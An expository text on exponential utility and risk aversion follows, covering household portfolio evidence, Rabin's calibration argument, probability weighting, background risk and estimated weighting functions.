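Exponential utility makes a sharp prediction about investment. Schütte (2017), in *Retirement Wealth Under Fixed Limits*, derives the best strategy for an investor who can move money freely between a stock and a safe bond. With a zero interest rate, the amount to hold in the stock is

expected return / (γ × variance of the return).

Wealth does not appear in the formula. With an expected return of 5 per cent a year, a standard deviation of 20 per cent and γ = 0.00001, the investor holds 125,000 in stocks whether their wealth is 200,000 or 20 million.

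Households do not behave as cash additivity requires. In a 2008 article, the economists Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella used a survey that asked Italian households the most they would pay for a hypothetical security with equal chances of a net gain of 10 million lire (about 5,000 euros) and the loss of the whole price. They estimated that absolute risk aversion is about 0.7 per cent lower in households whose consumption, their measure of a household's resources, is 1 per cent higher. Under exponential utility, it would be the same, and under logarithmic utility, it would be 1 per cent lower. But they compared different households, and some may have become rich because they were willing to take risks.

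Following the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel did this with American households in a study also published in 2008. When a household's wealth changed, the share of its liquid wealth in risky assets barely moved, so the amount rose roughly in proportion to wealth. But they found that households rebalance their portfolios slowly, so part of the pattern may reflect inertia. Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini compared Swedish twins, which removes the effects of a shared upbringing and, for identical twins, of genes. The share in risky assets rose with financial wealth. None of these studies assigns wealth at random, but they have different weaknesses, and all of their findings are evidence against people keeping a constant amount in stocks regardless of wealth.

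Laboratory experiments control the gambles better but can hardly change a person's wealth. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, subjects made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. Subjects chose the safer lottery 5.2 times on average, and 6.0 times when the prizes were 20 times as large. Exponential utility with γ = 0.2 per dollar predicts five safe choices at the small stakes but nine at the large ones. This is evidence against the exponential shape, although the experiment varied the stakes and not wealth. When subjects repeated the small-stakes choices after the large ones, the average was 5.3, close to the original 5.2, but their winnings were too small compared with most people's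 lifetime wealth for this to be a strong test of whether wealth matters.

There is similar evidence for gambles with unknown probabilities. Ozbek cites a 2019 experiment in which Baillon and Placido rejected constant ambiguity aversion, the hypothesis that people's dislike of unknown odds stays the same as they become better off. Most of the evidence suggested that this dislike decreases. Ozbek cautions that not all such experiments separate the overall level of well-being from other influences.

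### What one small refusal implies

Suppose someone with exponential utility turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. Then

½ exp(100γ) + ½ exp(−110γ) ≥ 1,

which requires γ to be at least about 0.00091. Now offer the same person an even chance of losing L or gaining any amount at all. The loss alone contributes ½ exp(γL) to the corresponding sum, and this exceeds 1 when L is greater than (log 2)/γ, or about 763. The person therefore refuses every even bet with a loss above 763, even if the gain is a billion. Marginal utility halves with each additional 763 of wealth, so all possible gains together are worth no more than a loss of 763. By the investment formula, this person would also hold at most about 1,400 in stocks, however rich they were.

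Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that a person with any concave utility function, exponential or not, who turns down a small bet at every level of wealth must also turn down very attractive large ones. The table compares Rabin's results with the exponential case. The last two columns give losses at which the person refuses a 50–50 bet however large the gain.

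| Small even bet refused | Smallest γ | Exponential utility | Any concave utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose 100, gain 101 | 0.000099 | above 7,001 | 10,000 |
| lose 100, gain 105 | 0.00048 | above 1,456 | 2,000 |
| lose 100, gain 110 | 0.00091 | above 763 | 1,000 |

Rabin's argument has a key assumption, that a person refuses a small bet at every level of wealth. In an online discussion of the argument, Gelman (2005) suggests calling this assumption "translation invariance", which is another name for cash additivity. It is an extra assumption for a general utility function, but under exponential utility it follows from refusing the bet at any one level of wealth.

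One reply is that no sensible expected-utility maximiser would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. With logarithmic utility, for example, a person refuses it only if their wealth is below 1,100. But then curvature of utility cannot explain why people with ordinary wealth refuse such bets. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, also show that refusing the bet over a fairly short range of wealth is enough to produce absurd results. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at every wealth level in a range of 20,000 must, at the bottom of that range, also refuse an even chance of losing 3,450 or gaining 10 million.

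Wealthy people also refuse such bets. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite a survey of clients of an American bank whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. If exponential utility explained this choice, the clients who made it would also refuse every even-chance bet with a possible loss above about $3,800, however large the possible gain.

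Another reply, which *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) attributes to Cox and Sadiraj, is that Rabin's problem arises for utility of wealth but not for utility of income. If utility depends on gains and losses relative to starting wealth, a kink at zero can explain why people refuse small bets without severe curvature elsewhere. Under the function with slopes 0.5 and 2, a person refuses the small bet but accepts a possible loss of 763 against a possible gain above 3,052. This reply does not help exponential utility, because it ranks gambles the same way whether applied to income or to total wealth.

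Rabin also discusses Paul Samuelson's example of a colleague who refused an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200 but would have accepted a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets have an expected gain of 5,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance of any loss. Under exponential utility, independent additivity makes the package worth a hundred times one bet, so anyone who refuses one bet must refuse the package.

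Exponential utility is still usable for large decisions if one chooses γ with large losses in mind. At γ = 0.00001, a person can accept fifty-fifty bets with losses of up to about 69,000, and values the small bet at 4.94, almost its mean of 5. The curvature of utility then barely affects the value of small bets, so any reluctance to take them must have another cause.

### Probability weighting and background risk

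Probability weighting explains the refusal without the absurd consequence. With linear utility and w(1/2) = 0.45, the small bet is worth 0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 100 = −5.5, so the person refuses it. But they would risk losing 763 for an even chance of gaining more than about 933, because they accept any even-chance bet whose gain is more than 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 times the loss. Safra and Segal agree that linear utility with probability weighting can combine noticeable caution about small bets with sensible attitudes to large ones. The caution about small bets is first-order risk aversion, which comes from the weighting and does not depend on wealth.

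The explanation weakens once the person considers other risks. Nobody's wealth is certain, so the real choice is between existing wealth W and W + X. Take w(p) = 0.8p + 0.2p², which is convex and has w(1/2) = 0.45. With linear utility, the certainty equivalent of any payoff is its mean minus one tenth of the average gap between two independent draws from it. For the small bet alone, the average gap is 105, so the certainty equivalent is 5 − 10.5 = −5.5. If W is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000, the bet adds only about 6.2 to the average gap and raises the certainty equivalent by about 4.4. The person accepts the bet if the standard deviation of W is above about 108.

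According to Freeman's *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility* (2016), John Quiggin proved more generally that an independent background risk with a mean of zero or less reduces risk aversion if utility is linear, the probability weighting is risk averse and the person combines all risks into one distribution. The 2008 version of Safra and Segal's paper extends Rabin's criticism to general non-expected-utility theories. According to Mu and colleagues, it shows that under a smoothness condition, a risk-averse person who refuses a small favourable bet under every background risk must also refuse very attractive large bets.

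Mu and colleagues go further and assume only that preferences respect first-order dominance. Let g be the density of W, and suppose that its proportional growth rate never exceeds 1/s. Let R(X) be 1/γ, where γ is the value at which a person with exponential utility is indifferent to the bet X. For the small bet, R(X) is about 1,101. If R(X) ≤ s, then W + X dominates W, so everyone who prefers more money should accept the bet.

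The proof treats the distribution function G of W as a utility function. Dominance requires P(W + X ≤ a) = E[G(a − X)] to be at most G(a) for every a. In other words, someone with utility G would refuse the reversed bet −X at every level of wealth. A risk seeker with utility exp(x/s) refuses −X exactly when E[exp(−X/s)] ≤ 1, which is the condition R(X) ≤ s. The limit on the growth of g makes G at least as risk averse as that risk seeker, so someone with utility G also refuses −X.

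For the small bet, a standard deviation of 1,557 is enough if W has a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, and 1,997 if W has a logistic distribution. Mu and colleagues estimate the risk of investing $100,000 in an American stock index fund at about $1,000 for a day and $15,000 for a year. For a normal background, the result requires a lower limit on wealth. If mean wealth is $100,000 and the lower limit is zero, the standard deviation must be at least $10,498.

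With exponential tails as thick as these, a person with exponential utility has an expected utility of minus infinity with or without the bet, so expected utility can't rank the two options, even though taking the bet is dominant. If the tails are thin enough to keep expected utility finite, the independent background risk cancels and the person still refuses the bet, along with every 50-50 bet that could lose more than 763.

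A person with probability weighting can also keep refusing small bets by evaluating risks in stages, with the bet settled before the background risk, as Freeman proposes. Under linear or exponential utility, cash additivity makes the combined value of the bet and the background risk equal to the sum of their separate values, so the background risk does not affect the choice. But when the background risk is large enough for Mu and colleagues' theorem to apply, this person turns down a distribution of final wealth that dominates the one they keep.

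Freeman cites laboratory, survey and portfolio evidence that background risk tends to make people more averse to other risks. None of the cash-additive versions considered here explains this. Exponential utility without weighting predicts no effect, linear utility with risk-averse weighting predicts less aversion if the person combines the risks, and evaluation by stages again predicts no effect. Freeman proves that evaluation by stages can produce the observed increase for a class of utility functions that includes the logarithm and the power functions, whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth.

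Perhaps people ignore their other risks when they judge a gamble. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that the outcomes of the gamble at hand come to mind more easily than background wealth. Rabin likewise combines a strong dislike of losses with a tendency to judge each risk in isolation. On this account, a person can be cautious about small bets at every level of wealth, but we can infer little from that caution about how they should manage all their risks together.

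### What shape does the weighting function have?

In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a weighting function from the certainty equivalents that 25 graduate students gave for two-outcome gambles. For gains, they fitted

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61, and they found a similar function for losses. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu published a more detailed study in 1999 with ten participants, each of whom valued 165 gambles over gains. They fitted

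w(p) = dp^c / (dp^c + (1 − p)^c)

and obtained d = 0.77 and c = 0.44 from the median answers, though individuals differed considerably. The table compares these functions with the convex one used above.

| Weighting function | w(0.05) | w(0.5) | w(0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, median | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 0.8p + 0.2p² | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

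Both estimated functions have an inverse S shape and put w(1/2) below one half, so a person with linear utility and either function would refuse the small bet. The estimates are only a rough guide to the w of a person with exponential rank-dependent utility, because they come from small samples and depend on the utility function fitted at the same time, and because Tversky and Kahneman's theory weights gains and losses separately.

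A convex w can come close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for even chances and near-certain gains, but it cannot reproduce the extra weight on long shots. Since w(0) = 0, a convex w lies on or below the line segment from the origin to any point on its graph, so if w(0.95) = 0.79, then w(0.5) is at most 0.42 and w(0.05) at most 0.04. This is an advantage for an insurer or a supervisor, because the extra weight would let a small chance of a large gain offset too much of a possible loss, but it makes a convex w the wrong choice for predicting who buys lottery tickets.
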